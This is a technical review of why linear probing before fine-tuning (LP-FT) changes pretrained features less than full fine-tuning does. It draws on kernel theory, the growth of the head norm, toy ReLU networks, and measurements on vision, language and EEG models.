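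Even for the same total change in the logit, the large head reduces feature movement by much less than 25-fold. The features move 0.091 with the small head and 0.039 with the large one, a factor of 2.3. The reduction is this small because most of the logit change with the small head already comes from adjusting the head itself, which doesn't move the features, whereas 98% of the change with the large head comes through the features.

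The last column equals $\lVert v\rVert/(\lVert v\rVert^2 + P)$, which rises until $\lVert v\rVert^2 = P$ and then falls. Enlarging a small head therefore increases feature change at first, and further growth reduces it only once $F$ outweighs $P$. LP apparently makes the head large enough for this on CB, where Tomihari and Sato found that $F$ accounts for about 20% of the logit change at the start of FT and nearly all of it after LP.

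Equation (2) covers only one step with fixed residuals, so it cannot represent an earlier fit. Ren and colleagues' formula for the final weights can, because it covers training to zero loss. For a single training example with an input of length 1, their formula gives a feature movement of $\lVert v\rVert/(\lVert v\rVert^2+P)$ times the initial residual. This is the same expression as in the table, except that $P$ lacks the 1 for the bias because their model has none. The claim about the norm therefore holds in the NTK regime for a sufficiently large head, but showing this requires the formula for the final weights in addition to Equation (2).

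The optimizer also matters. Equations (1) and (2) describe plain gradient descent, but Tomihari and Sato trained their models with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. If a larger head multiplies all the gradients in the feature extractor by 25, Adam's steps stay roughly the same size. The features then move about as far per step as they would with a small head, but that movement changes the logits 25 times as much. This makes an earlier fit easier to achieve without requiring a smaller learning rate.

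A large head norm reduces how far an example's features must move only once they are on the correct side of the boundary between classes. Suppose a single logit separates two classes, and an example's features lie 0.2 on the wrong side of the boundary. Multiplying the head and bias by 25 leaves the boundary in the same place, so with a fixed head the features must still move 0.2 to cross it. Reaching a logit of 3, or 95% confidence, then takes a further movement of 3 with a head of norm 1, but only 0.12 with a head of norm 25.

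The same rescaling also changes the residuals. The misclassified example has a logit of −0.2 with the small head and −5 with the large one, so its residual rises from 0.55 to 0.99. The residuals of correctly classified examples fall. Rescaling the head before fine-tuning therefore changes both its norm and the residuals, even though they appear as separate factors in equations (1) and (2).

### Why the head grows under cross-entropy

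Cross-entropy loss falls as the model becomes more confident in correct answers. In the three-class example, doubling the logits lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 when the first class is correct. Doubling the head's parameters is one way to double the logits.

Tomihari and Sato make this precise by writing the logit of class $k$ on example $i$, without the bias, as $\lVert v_k\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert\cos\tau_{ki}$, where $\tau_{ki}$ is the angle between the head vector and the feature vector. The derivative of the loss with respect to the norm is

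$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\lVert v_k\rVert} = \sum_{i:\,y_i\ne k}p_k(x_i)\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert\cos\tau_{ki} \;-\; \sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\big(1-p_k(x_i)\big)\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert\cos\tau_{ki}$$

Training turns $v_k$ towards the examples of class $k$, so its cosine with them becomes positive, and away from the other examples, so its cosine with those tends to become negative. Both sums then make the derivative negative, so gradient descent increases the norm. If some head classifies every training example correctly, increasing its norm always lowers the loss further, so the norm has no finite optimum.

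Tomihari and Sato expect the norm of the head to grow more in LP than in FT because in LP only the head can change to fit the labels, whereas in FT the features can change too. This argument is particularly strong when the pretrained features of different examples are similar. On CB, they report an average cosine similarity of 0.997 between these features. Two vectors of equal length with this cosine differ by only about 8% of their length, so a head needs large weights to give them clearly different logits.

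Their other reason is that FT can fit the training data almost perfectly, which brings the derivative close to zero. LP usually cannot, so they expect its derivative to stay negative. This argument is weaker, because when no head can classify all the examples correctly, the loss on the misclassified ones increases with the norm of the head. In the three-class example, doubling the logits raises the loss from 2.41 to 4.14 if the last class is the correct one. The total loss is therefore usually lowest at a finite norm, where the derivative is zero.

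The training procedure also contributes to the difference. Tomihari and Sato fitted the probe by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights and chose its strength by cross-validation, while fine-tuning ran for ten epochs with a small learning rate. Cross-entropy tends to enlarge the head, but a strong penalty can reverse this growth, and on one of nine datasets the head after LP was close to zero. The head's final size also depends on the features and the length of training.

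### How the kernel account refines feature distortion

If the feature extractor is linear, $\phi(x) = Bx$, its kernel is simply the dot product of the inputs, $\Theta^\phi(x,x_i) = \langle x,x_i\rangle I$. Equation (2) becomes

$$\phi^{\text{FT}}(x)-\phi_0(x) = \eta\sum_i\langle x,x_i\rangle V_0^\top\delta_i$$

If an input is orthogonal to every training input, all the dot products are zero and fine-tuning does not change its features (Corollary 1 of Tomihari and Sato). This recovers the lemma on which Kumar and colleagues built their proof. In the directions that the training data cover, the head norm and the residual determine how far the features move, and so how large the mismatch with the uncovered directions becomes. The kernel account therefore refines the feature-distortion explanation.

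The split into $P$ and $F$ also shows what happens to predictions in the uncovered directions. With one output and no bias, the kernel in the two-layer model is

$$\Theta(x,x') = x^\top B^\top B x' + \lVert v\rVert^2\,x^\top x'$$

In the two-input example, the training input (1, 0) and the unseen input (0, 1) are orthogonal, so the second term is zero. The first term is $0.6\times0.8 = 0.48$. To first order, training changes the prediction on the unseen input only by changing the head. If the head is large enough that most of the learning happens in the features, the head changes little, and predictions in directions the training data doesn't cover stay close to the probe's.

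This helps where the probe was right, but it also preserves the probe's errors. That is why the head that starts at 2 in the two-input example keeps almost all of its error on the unseen input. The norm can therefore help explain why LP-FT retains LP's accuracy on OOD data, but not why LP-FT would exceed that accuracy.

In a deep network, the kernel between a training input and an OOD input is generally not zero, so training moves the features of both. Equation (2) still applies, but the size of the OOD movement depends on how the pretrained network relates the two inputs, and no general result describes this dependence. Tomihari and Sato derive no bound on OOD error.

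### Limits of the approximation

Tomihari and Sato say the main limitation of their theory is its reliance on the NTK regime, which may not capture all of training. They also model fine-tuning as one epoch of gradient descent, which in the proof is a single step on the full training set. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, during which the residuals, the head and the kernel all change.

The approximation can fail badly for a small head. In the two-input example, equation (2) gives no feature change because the head starts at $V_0 = 0$. In the exact solution, the head grows first and then moves the feature by 0.298. The distortion that the original theory attributes to FT can thus build up after the empirical NTK is computed. A probed head that already fits the data changes less, so the approximation probably describes the second stage of LP-FT better than it describes FT.

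Some evidence suggests that the kernel is fairly stable in pretrained networks. Ren and colleagues sampled 50 inputs and tracked the feature extractor's kernel for all 2,500 pairs during training. It changed more slowly when the feature extractor was pretrained than when the network was trained from random weights. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that regularized fine-tuning of language models stays in the linearized regime. That result supports the approximation only for regularized fine-tuning.

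*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that, for a pretrained feature extractor with a random Gaussian head, the NTK at the start of fine-tuning converges to a kernel with an explicit formula as the width grows. This setting matches FT, but the result does not carry over directly to LP-FT, because a probed head depends on the features and the training labels.

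Because the theory assumes a constant kernel, it also can't describe fine-tuning that builds a feature absent from pretraining. Under a constant kernel, the derivatives of the pretrained network determine how changes to the weights affect the outputs throughout fine-tuning. Building a new feature would require those derivatives to change substantially, which takes fine-tuning outside the NTK regime.

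## Theory in networks that must learn a new feature: where probing first does not protect

Boursier and Flammarion use a small nonlinear network to analyse tasks that need a feature missing from pretraining. They conclude that LP-FT delays the damage to the pretrained features but does not prevent it.

### A network with one missing feature

The inputs $x$ are lists of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers. A fixed "teacher" network with $m+1$ hidden units generates the labels:

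$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{m+1}\sigma(w_i^\star\cdot x), \qquad \sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$$

The function $\sigma$, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The directions $w_i^\star$ are the features of the task, and the theory assumes that they have length one and are orthogonal to each other. The network to be fine-tuned has the same form, with hidden weights $w_i$ and a head made up of the output weights $a_i$:

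$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m+1}a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

Pretraining has already found the first $m$ features exactly. The last hidden unit starts with very small weights in a random direction, like a unit that pretraining left unused. To fit the task perfectly, fine-tuning has to turn this unit towards $w_{m+1}^\star$ and set every output weight to 1 (if the hidden weights have length one).

### How the probe makes up for the missing feature

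LP cannot turn the last unit, but it can reduce the error by slightly increasing the weights on the old units. A ReLU unit's output is never negative and averages about 0.40 here, so the larger weights can make up for part of the missing unit's average output.

The formulas in Boursier and Flammarion's proof give the size of this adjustment. With unlimited data, and if the last unit's random direction is orthogonal to all the features, LP sets each old weight to

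$$a_i = 1+\frac{1}{m+\pi}$$

For $m=20$ this is 1.043. If the old weights stay at 1 and the network ignores the missing feature, the mean squared error is 0.5. LP lowers it to 0.356. Fine-tuning then has to learn the new feature and also bring the old weights back to 1. Boursier and Flammarion argue that the old features change during this readjustment because ordinary fine-tuning updates both layers at the same rate.

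The head learns the wrong weights on the old features only because it has no bias term. When the features are orthogonal and the inputs are normally distributed, the outputs of the hidden units are independent, so a head with a bias would set the bias to 0.40 and leave the old weights at exactly 1.

The old features would still move, though. For a residual $r$, gradient flow on the mean squared error changes an old feature at the rate

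$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=2a_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\mathbf{1}(w_i\cdot x>0)\,x\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. The residual still contains the missing unit's output, which is large when $x$ points along $w_{m+1}^\star$. The expectation has a component of $1/4$ in that direction, so every old feature begins to turn towards the missing one at a rate of $a_i/2$. The linear theorem for LP-FT rules this out by assuming features so good that the probe leaves no residual.

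With unlimited data, the damage would be temporary if training reached zero error, because zero error requires the correct features. The damage lasts when the training data are limited and many sets of features fit them.

### Keeping the head fitted throughout training

Instead of fitting the head once at the start, two-timescale training gives it a much higher learning rate than the hidden layer for the whole of fine-tuning. ULMFiT, the 2018 recipe for language models, already used smaller learning rates for earlier layers. In the theory the ratio of the two rates is infinite, so the head is always the best one for the current features:

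$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-\nabla_W L\big(a(W),W\big), \qquad a(W)=\arg\min_a L(a,W)$$

Doubling $w_i$ has the same effect on a ReLU network's output as doubling $a_i$. When no small change to $a_i$ can reduce the loss, neither can a small change to the length of $w_i$. The hidden weight vectors therefore change only in direction.

A feature turns at a speed proportional to $1/\lVert w_i\rVert^2$. One factor of $1/\lVert w_i\rVert$ arises because a step of a given size turns a short vector further. The other arises because a short vector needs a large output weight to have the same effect on the output, and this weight multiplies the vector's gradient. As the unused unit's starting length goes to zero, the ratio of its turning speed to the others' goes to infinity, so the unit can turn to the missing direction before the pretrained features have moved.

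Boursier and Flammarion prove that, with high probability, the unused unit converges to the missing feature in this limit. The number of training examples must be at least a constant times $d$, however many features pretraining has learned, whereas learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of $md$ examples. The result also requires $d$ to be at least of order $m^2$, so that the unit's random starting direction is unlikely to lead it to a wrong solution where training gets stuck.

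### The toy experiment

The researchers then compared the methods on a network with $m=20$, $d=500$ and 4,000 training examples. They drew the teacher's hidden and output weights at random, so the features were no longer exactly orthogonal. The unused unit's weights were about 1,000 times smaller than the other units' weights. For two-timescale training, they used a learning rate of $10^{-2}$ for the head and $10^{-5}$ for the hidden layer.

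They measured feature distortion by the error on the pretraining task. After fine-tuning, they froze the features, fitted a new head to labels from the pretraining teacher and computed the mean squared error. This error measures how much of the old information the features have lost, so it ignores changes that a new head can undo, such as a feature growing longer. The linear theory instead concerns how unevenly the features move.

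FT and LP-FT ended with comparable pretraining errors, while two-timescale training caused almost no distortion. Every method except LP reached nearly zero training loss, so their test losses differed because they found different solutions. FT had the worst test loss of the methods that started from pretrained features. LP-FT did well early on, but its test loss rose after reaching its lowest point at epoch 160.

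At epoch 160, LP-FT had not yet learned the new feature properly. By epoch 5,000 it had partly learned it, but its test loss had risen. Boursier and Flammarion attribute the increase to damage to the old features over the same period. Those features had turned only about 4.4 degrees from their original directions, a cosine similarity of roughly 0.997, but this was enough to make predictions worse. A similarity score close to 1 therefore does not rule out harmful feature change.

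The hidden layer has 10,500 weights, more than twice the number of training examples, so it can fit the data by distorting the old features. Two-timescale training fits the same data without distorting them. L2-SP, which penalises the distance between the hidden weights and their pretrained values, also preserved the features and generalised well. Both methods took many more epochs than LP-FT to reach their best test loss. Applying the L2-SP penalty to the head as well made the results much worse, which fits the theory's requirement that the head be free to adapt.

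The near-tie between FT and LP-FT did not fully hold in a more realistic experiment, in which the researchers actually pretrained the network. They pretrained 100 hidden units on a task with 20 features, then fine-tuned the network with 8,000 examples on a task that used ten of those features and one new one. Both methods still damaged the pretrained features, but LP-FT damaged them less.

The training and test inputs have the same distribution, so all these test losses are ID. The experiment shows that LP-FT can lose pretrained information when a feature is missing. The drop in OOD accuracy would depend on whether predictions on the shifted data require that information.

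### A proof that probing first reduces distortion

A result from private machine learning seems to support the opposite conclusion. Differential privacy guarantees that a trained model reveals little about whether any particular example was in its training data. A common way to achieve it is to limit the size of each example's gradient and add random noise at every training step.

In *Characterizing the Training Dynamics of Private Fine-Tuning with Langevin Diffusion*, Ke, Hou and colleagues (2025) show that private FT can distort pretrained features because the random head is misaligned with them. They prove that private LP-FT can reduce this distortion. They also derive approximate upper and lower bounds on the training loss of private LP and FT in two-layer ReLU networks. For two-layer linear networks, they derive upper bounds without the approximation.

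The two results are compatible because they concern different sources of distortion. If the random head causes the distortion, LP removes much of it before the features start to move. In Boursier and Flammarion's network, the missing feature also causes distortion, and no head can correct that. FT is affected by both sources, and LP-FT mainly by the missing feature.

The quantities they analyse also differ. Ke and colleagues bound the training loss. In the toy experiment, FT, LP-FT and two-timescale training all bring the training loss close to zero and differ only on new data, so a bound on training loss could not distinguish them.

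The noise added in private training is another reason to start with LP. *On the Convergence of Differentially-Private Fine-tuning* (Ke, Hou and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, models private training of a linear network as gradient flow with continuous random noise. For LP, its upper bound on the expected loss approaches the error of the best probe plus $k\sigma^2$, where $k$ is the number of head weights and $\sigma$ is the noise scale. FT also adds noise to the $kd$ weights of the feature extractor. This noise moves the features even in directions that the training data don't cover, whatever the starting head.

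The group also tested how to divide ten epochs of training between the two stages, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. With noise, LP beat FT on ID test data, and a mixture of the two beat both. Without noise, FT for all ten epochs did best, and accuracy fell as more epochs went to LP. Probing first therefore improved ID accuracy only when noise was added, so this experiment is weak evidence about ordinary LP-FT. Privacy also limits the number of training steps, because each step uses up part of the privacy budget, and delaying distortion may be nearly as good as preventing it in such a short run.

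### Lazy and rich learning

Whether fine-tuning learns a new feature depends partly on the sizes of the weights in different layers. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) describes two training regimes. In the lazy regime, which the constant-kernel theory describes, the network stays close to its linear approximation and its features hardly change. In the rich regime, the kernel changes during training and the network learns task-specific features.

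Large starting weights tend to produce lazy learning, and small ones tend to produce rich learning. But even a network with small weights can be lazy if the weights in one layer are much larger than those in another. Dominé and colleagues measure this imbalance in two-layer linear networks as the difference between the two layers' squared weight matrices, the same quantity that stays constant in the linear theory of feature distortion.

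Anguita works out what the imbalance does to fine-tuning in a diagonal linear network. Each input is multiplied by an early weight and then by an output weight, and the product of the two is the input's coefficient. After pretraining, the output weights are all reset to the same size $\gamma$, and two opposing copies of each chain make the network's initial output zero. Many sets of coefficients fit the fine-tuning data. Training selects the set with the smallest total penalty, where a coefficient $z$ contributes

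$$q(z)=\frac{s}{4}\left(1-\sqrt{1+u^2}+u\,\operatorname{arcsinh}u\right),\qquad u=\frac{2z}{s}$$

If the overall scale of the weights before pretraining was very small, then

$$s=2(1+\lambda)\lvert z_0\rvert+\gamma^2$$

Here $z_0$ is the input's coefficient after pretraining. The relative scale $\lambda$ runs from −1, when the output weights dominated before pretraining, to 1, when the early weights did.

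If $s$ is large compared with $z$, the penalty is close to $z^2/(2s)$. Such a quadratic penalty favours spreading the solution over many inputs, which is typical of lazy learning. If $s$ is small, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to $|z|$ and favours using a few inputs, as in rich learning. A larger $z_0$ increases $s$ and lowers the penalty, so inputs that mattered in pretraining are cheaper to use again. Together these effects produce four regimes:

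| Regime | Favours pretrained features | Favours solutions with few features | Typical setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | yes | no | $\lambda$ near 1, small overall scale |
| Rich, independent of pretraining | no | yes | $\lambda$ near −1, $\gamma$ near 0 |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | partly | partly | intermediate $\lambda$, small $\gamma$ |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | no | no | very large $\gamma$ or overall scale |

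The first regime reuses features with little change, the second learns the task mostly from scratch, and the third does some of both. Anguita proves that no setting can have both preferences at full strength.

Lowering $\lambda$ improves generalization if the fine-tuning task needs only a tenth of the pretrained features, but worsens it if the task needs all of them. When there was too little pretraining data to learn the features accurately, a negative $\lambda$ can help even if both tasks use the same features, because it leaves the network freer to correct them.

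### What this implies for a head enlarged by probing

The formula for $s$ also shows how the size of the starting head affects feature reuse. Suppose $\lambda=0$ and fine-tuning can fit the data by giving a coefficient of 1 either to an input that pretraining used ($z_0=1$) or to one it did not use ($z_0=0$).

| Size of the output weights $\gamma$ | Penalty for the pretrained input | Penalty for the unused input | Ratio |
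|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.233 | 2.498 | 10.7 |
| 1 | 0.161 | 0.413 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.0049 | 0.0050 | 1.02 |

With small output weights, the penalty for using the new input is about 11 times the penalty for reusing the old one. With large output weights, the two penalties are nearly equal, and pretraining barely affects which solution fine-tuning reaches.

Because LP usually enlarges the head, it may push fine-tuning towards the lazy regime. This is an inference, since Anguita studies a head reset to a uniform size, not a probed one. It agrees with the head-norm argument that a large enough head reduces feature change. But a probed network does not start from zero output, so it wouldn't lose the benefit of pretraining in the way the last row of the table suggests. The probe's predictions already use the pretrained features, and the lazy regime would affect only the correction that fine-tuning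 adds to those predictions.

On this reading, a large head should help most when the probe is nearly right and the correction is small, and less when the correction depends on one or a few missing features, which rich learning is better at finding. Anguita's experiments are consistent with this disadvantage. In a ResNet pretrained on 98 classes of CIFAR-100, scaling down the final layer before fine-tuning on the other two classes improved generalization at intermediate sample sizes. These were ID tests without a probing stage, so they do not show whether the larger head produced by LP has the same disadvantage in LP-FT.

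## Measurements of feature change across models and datasets

The feature-distortion explanation makes several predictions about ordinary training runs, all of which Kumar and colleagues tested on deep networks. FT should move the features of ID examples further than those of OOD examples, and LP-FT should move both much less than FT does. FT should also do worse than LP on OOD data throughout training if the pretrained features are good and the shift is large.

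### Distances before and after fine-tuning

For each held-out example, the group computed the Euclidean distance between its feature vectors before and after fine-tuning. On Living-17, FT moved the features by an average of 0.0188 for ID examples and 0.0167 for OOD examples, while LP-FT moved them by 0.0011 and 0.0009. The table lists the ID distances for all five training sets, alongside LP-FT's gain in OOD accuracy over FT. One of these sets, Entity-30, contains photographs in 30 categories, such as fruit and insects.

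| Training data | Distance, FT | Distance, LP-FT | Ratio | OOD gain of LP-FT over FT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0223 | 0.0007 | 32 | 8.3 on STL, 1.2 on CIFAR-10.1 |
| Entity-30 | 0.0305 | 0.0003 | 100 | 1.6 |
| Living-17 | 0.0188 | 0.0011 | 17 | 4.8 |
| DomainNet | 2.076 | 0.0019 | 1,100 | 25.2 |
| FMoW | 0.0487 | 0.0057 | 9 | 4.8 |

The paper describes the reduction as 10 to 100 times, but the measured reductions range from about 9 to about 1,100 times. The DomainNet distances are not comparable with the others because that network started from CLIP features, which may be on a different scale. The ratio within each row avoids this problem.

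Larger reductions in feature movement did not consistently come with larger gains in accuracy. LP-FT moved the features about 100 times less than FT on Entity-30 and gained 1.6 points, while on FMoW it moved them only 9 times less and gained 4.8. DomainNet had both the largest reduction and the largest gain, but across the other four datasets, the gain did not increase with the reduction.

The difference between ID and OOD movement was also much smaller than in the linear model, where features do not move at all in directions the training data does not cover. Under FT, ID features moved 13% further than OOD features on Living-17, 17% further on Entity-30 and 30% further on DomainNet, but OOD features moved 15% further on FMoW. Kumar and colleagues count nine of ten comparisons in the predicted direction, but some of the nine differences are within the margin of error. For LP-FT on FMoW, for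 example, the two distances are 0.0057 and 0.0054, with 90% confidence intervals of nearly ±0.002.

Average distances also don't measure the direction in which features move. If fine-tuning moves the features of black bears (ID) and brown bears (OOD) in the same direction, one head can still fit both, but if it moves them in opposite directions, the mismatch is larger than either distance. The theory depends on a mismatch between ID and OOD features, and a small difference in average distance is only indirect evidence of one.

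### When fine-tuning falls behind the probe

FT might do badly on OOD data simply because it runs too long and overfits the training set. To test this, the group chose FT's learning rate and stopping point by OOD accuracy, which practitioners normally cannot do, and chose LP's penalty on large weights the same way. FT's average OOD accuracy rose from 59.3% to 61.3%, still well below LP's 67.1%.

FT outperformed LP on three of the ten shifts. Two of these, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, are test sets that closely replicate the training data, so FT's better results there are consistent with the theory. The third, FMoW, involves a large shift between continents, yet FT reached 40.2% and LP 37.1%. The pretrained features may be poor for FMoW, since FT reaches only 56.5% even on ID data, but the theory doesn't specify in advance how good the features must be. LP's average lead of nearly six points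 comes almost entirely from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where it led by 18 to 21 points, while the differences on the other seven shifts nearly cancel.

The group then tested the effects of feature quality and shift size. To lower feature quality, they replaced the MoCo-v2 network with a MoCo-v1 network whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse. FT then beat LP on Living-17 OOD accuracy by 71% to 66%, after losing by 77.8% to 82.2% with MoCo-v2. To test a small shift, they used CIFAR-10.1, where FT beat LP by 92.3% to 82.7%.

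Both results are consistent with the theory, but they do little to distinguish it from competing explanations. LP cannot repair bad features, so under almost any explanation, bad features should hurt LP most. On CIFAR-10.1, LP-FT reached 93.5% and still beat FT, although distortion should do little harm when the test data resemble the training data.

The group also compared FT and LP-FT checkpoints that had the same ID accuracy on CIFAR-10, 97.2%. On STL, LP-FT reached 90.2% and FT 81.8%. At least on this shift, LP-FT's advantage is therefore specific to the OOD data.

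Whether some feature change is better than none depends on the pretrained network. With CLIP networks on Living-17, LP, which leaves the features unchanged, had higher OOD accuracy than LP-FT: 78.6% versus 77.0% for a ResNet-50, and 87.6% versus 86.1% for a Vision Transformer. FT reached only 67.3% and 81.5%, so LP-FT closed most of the gap between FT and LP.

### Similarity scores and how much change a task needs

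Trivedi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three of the same training sets and measured feature change with CKA instead of distance. They used a MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and Living-17 and a CLIP ResNet-50 for DomainNet. LP always has a CKA of 1 because it leaves the features unchanged. The CIFAR-10 accuracies below are averages over STL10 and CIFAR-10.1.

| Training data | CKA, FT | CKA, LP-FT | OOD accuracy, LP | OOD accuracy, FT | OOD accuracy, LP-FT |
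|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 81.9% | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| DomainNet | 0.61 | 0.92 | 80.1% | 45.2% | 79.9% |
| Living-17 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 81.2% | 71.7% | 82.6% |

LP-FT kept the features closer to the pretrained ones on every dataset, but this improved OOD accuracy on only two of them. On CIFAR-10, both methods changed the features substantially and beat LP by about five points. The group concludes that the amount of change that helps depends on how similar the new task is to the pretraining data. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, which includes Living-17, so its features need little adjustment for Living-17 and more for CIFAR-10.

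The same similarity score can therefore accompany a good result or a bad one. FT on Living-17 and LP-FT on CIFAR-10 both scored about 0.78, but FT's OOD accuracy on Living-17 was almost ten points below LP's, while LP-FT's on CIFAR-10 was about five points above LP's.

These scores are limited evidence about distortion for three reasons. First, the group computed CKA on ID data, so the scores do not show whether ID and OOD features moved unevenly. Second, LP-FT needed very small learning rates and frozen parameters in the batch-normalization layers, which rescale activations inside the network, to give acceptable results. Some of the similarity between the LP-FT features and the pretrained ones may come from these settings rather than from the probed head. Third, FT on DomainNet was also 13 points worse than LP on ID test data, so its poor OOD accuracy is partly a general failure to learn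 the task well.

The two groups' CIFAR-10 results look quite different, even though both used a MoCo-v2 ResNet-50. Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT moved the features 32 times less than FT, while the other group's CKA scores of 0.79 and 0.68 are fairly close. The groups trained their networks separately, so different learning rates could explain the discrepancy, but the two measures can also indicate different amounts of change in the same network.

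CKA is unaffected by uniform scaling, so it stays at 1 if every feature vector doubles in length, even though each vector moves a distance equal to its original length. It also stays at 1 if every vector shifts by the same amount in the same direction, because CKA subtracts the average feature vector first. Features can therefore move a large distance without the network losing any information.

The opposite can happen when the features of different examples are very similar, as they are on CB. If two feature vectors differ by 8% of their length, they become identical when each moves 4% towards the other, and then no head can tell the two examples apart. Such small movements can rearrange the pattern that CKA measures. The theoretical bounds on feature change use distance, but CKA more directly measures whether the pretrained structure survives.

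### Head norm and kernel in a language model

Tomihari and Sato measured the head, the kernel and how much the features changed in RoBERTa-base, a Transformer language model. Their datasets included CB, which has three classes, and RTE, which tests the same skill with two. The table shows the head norm before and after LP, and the contribution of $F$, the part of the kernel that describes learning through the features. To calculate this contribution, they divided the size of the logit change due to $F$ by the size of the total logit change, both to first order at the start of fine-tuning.

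| Dataset | Head norm before LP | Head norm after LP | Contribution of $F$, FT | Contribution of $F$, LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 0.95 | 24.8 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| RTE | 0.78 | 31.0 | 0.21 | 0.99 |

The contribution of $F$ on two other language datasets, BoolQ and WiC, was about the same as on CB, at 0.21 and 0.22 for FT and at least 0.99 for LP-FT. Learning through the features therefore dominates after probing on all three datasets.

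The growth of $F$ depends on the head's norm and on how its direction relates to the features' own kernel, and probing changes both the norm and the direction. Because $F$ contains the head twice, a 26-fold increase in the norm on CB could be expected to increase $F$ about 680-fold, and the measured increase was about 520-fold. On RTE, the same reasoning gives an increase of about 1,600-fold, but the measured increase was only about 300-fold.

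The head norm barely changed during fine-tuning. On CB, it rose from 0.951 to 0.960 under FT and stayed at 24.8 under LP-FT. In a visualization of the network after FT, the features have separated by class, but the head vectors have barely moved. The random head in this network seems to have learned little, and the features moved to fit it, whereas feature distortion is usually described as features shifting while a random head learns. The head that starts at 2 in the two-input example behaves similarly, so a mismatch with OOD features can also arise this way.

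The researchers also tested how well the kernel describes what a network learns by training a classifier that used only the kernel, as a stand-in for linearized fine-tuning. With the LP-FT kernel, this classifier reached 86.3% test accuracy on CB, close to the 84.6% of actual LP-FT. On RTE it reached 51.2%, about chance for two classes, while actual LP-FT reached 76.8%. They computed the kernel from at most 250 examples, enough to cover all of CB's training data but only about a ninth of RTE's. The shortage of data may explain much of the failure on RTE, so only the CB result is a fair test of the approximation.

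### Less feature change without a clear gain in accuracy

For their OOD tests, Tomihari and Sato trained RoBERTa-base to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews and evaluated it on three other sentiment datasets. They also tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with and without probing first. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. The OOD figures below are averages over the three datasets.

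| Method | Feature change, ID | Feature change, OOD | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 0 | 0 | 83.0% | 49.8% |
| FT | 19.4 | 17.7 | 88.7% | 56.4% |
| LP-FT | 2.3 | 2.2 | 88.9% | 57.1% |
| LoRA | 11.6 | 7.7 | 86.1% | 58.3% |
| LP, then LoRA | 2.2 | 2.2 | 88.2% | 54.8% |

LP-FT changed the features about one-eighth as much as FT did, but its average OOD accuracy was only 0.7 points higher. It was about one point better on two of the datasets and slightly worse on the third. The standard deviations across training runs ranged from 0.8 to 2.7 points, so the difference could be noise. LP did by far the worst, which suggests that the pretrained features did not suit this task well enough for preserving them to help.

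The LoRA results are a stronger counterexample. Probing before LoRA reduced the feature change on OOD data by a factor of 3.5, yet OOD accuracy fell on all three datasets, by 3.5 points on average. The largest drop was from 55.3% to 48.8%, each with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Plain LoRA changed the features over three times as much as LP-FT did and had the highest average OOD accuracy in the comparison. Smaller feature changes did not improve robustness here, and with LoRA they may have reduced it.

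Tomihari and Sato report that LP-FT separates the classes better than FT on OOD data, as measured by Fisher's discriminant ratio, which compares the distance between classes with the spread within them. But in their own figures, the ratio is higher for LP-FT on only one of the three OOD datasets and slightly higher for FT on the other two.

The results on Amazon reviews fit the head-norm explanation well. FT reduced the average cosine similarity between the features of different reviews from 0.996 to 0.69. LP-FT left the features almost parallel, with an average similarity of 0.999, but classified the reviews as accurately as FT did. LP had raised the head norm to 120, so very small differences between features were enough to tell the classes apart. This supports the claim that a large head lets a network fit the labels with little feature change, but it doesn't show that such a network is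 more robust.

### Why these comparisons cannot identify the cause

Probing changes the head's accuracy, norm and confidence all at once, so less feature change under LP-FT is compatible with all four explanations and does not favour any of them.

The learning rate often differs between FT and LP-FT as well. On Amazon, Tomihari and Sato used a learning rate for LP-FT that was a tenth of the one for FT. Because Adam's step size depends mainly on the learning rate, this difference alone could account for most of the eightfold reduction in feature change. On CB, the learning rate for LP-FT was also a tenth of the one for FT, but the features moved only 1.8 times less (11.5 with LP-FT and 21.1 with FT). Feature change also depends on the number of steps and how consistent their direction is.

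Kumar and colleagues likewise found that the learning rate with the best ID validation accuracy tended to be smaller for LP-FT. The smaller learning rate could reduce feature movement independently of the probed head, or it could be part of how the probed head reduces movement, if a large head makes big steps unstable. Distinguishing these possibilities requires experiments that change one factor and hold the others fixed.

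### A recent comparison in brain-recording models

Researchers now often use the distortion theory to explain why FT does worse than a frozen probe, even in studies that do not measure feature change. In *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice*, Kokate, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested five networks pretrained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Because datasets differ in the number and positions of electrodes, the group compared ways of fitting each recording to the input a network requires, using both LP and FT on five tasks.

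FT scored more than one point below the frozen probe in 28 of the 109 combinations of network, task and input method. In at least three of the tasks, the test recordings came from people absent from the training data, so the comparisons on those tasks involve some distribution shift, though the paper does not present them as OOD tests.

The losses were concentrated in particular networks. EEGPT did worse under FT in 19 of 24 combinations, with an average change of −5.1 points. CBraMod improved in 19 of 25, with an average gain of 5.9 points. BENDR never lost accuracy and gained 17 points on average. Its frozen features were no better than chance on the four-class tasks, so its gain is consistent with the condition that FT should lose to LP only when the pretrained features are good.

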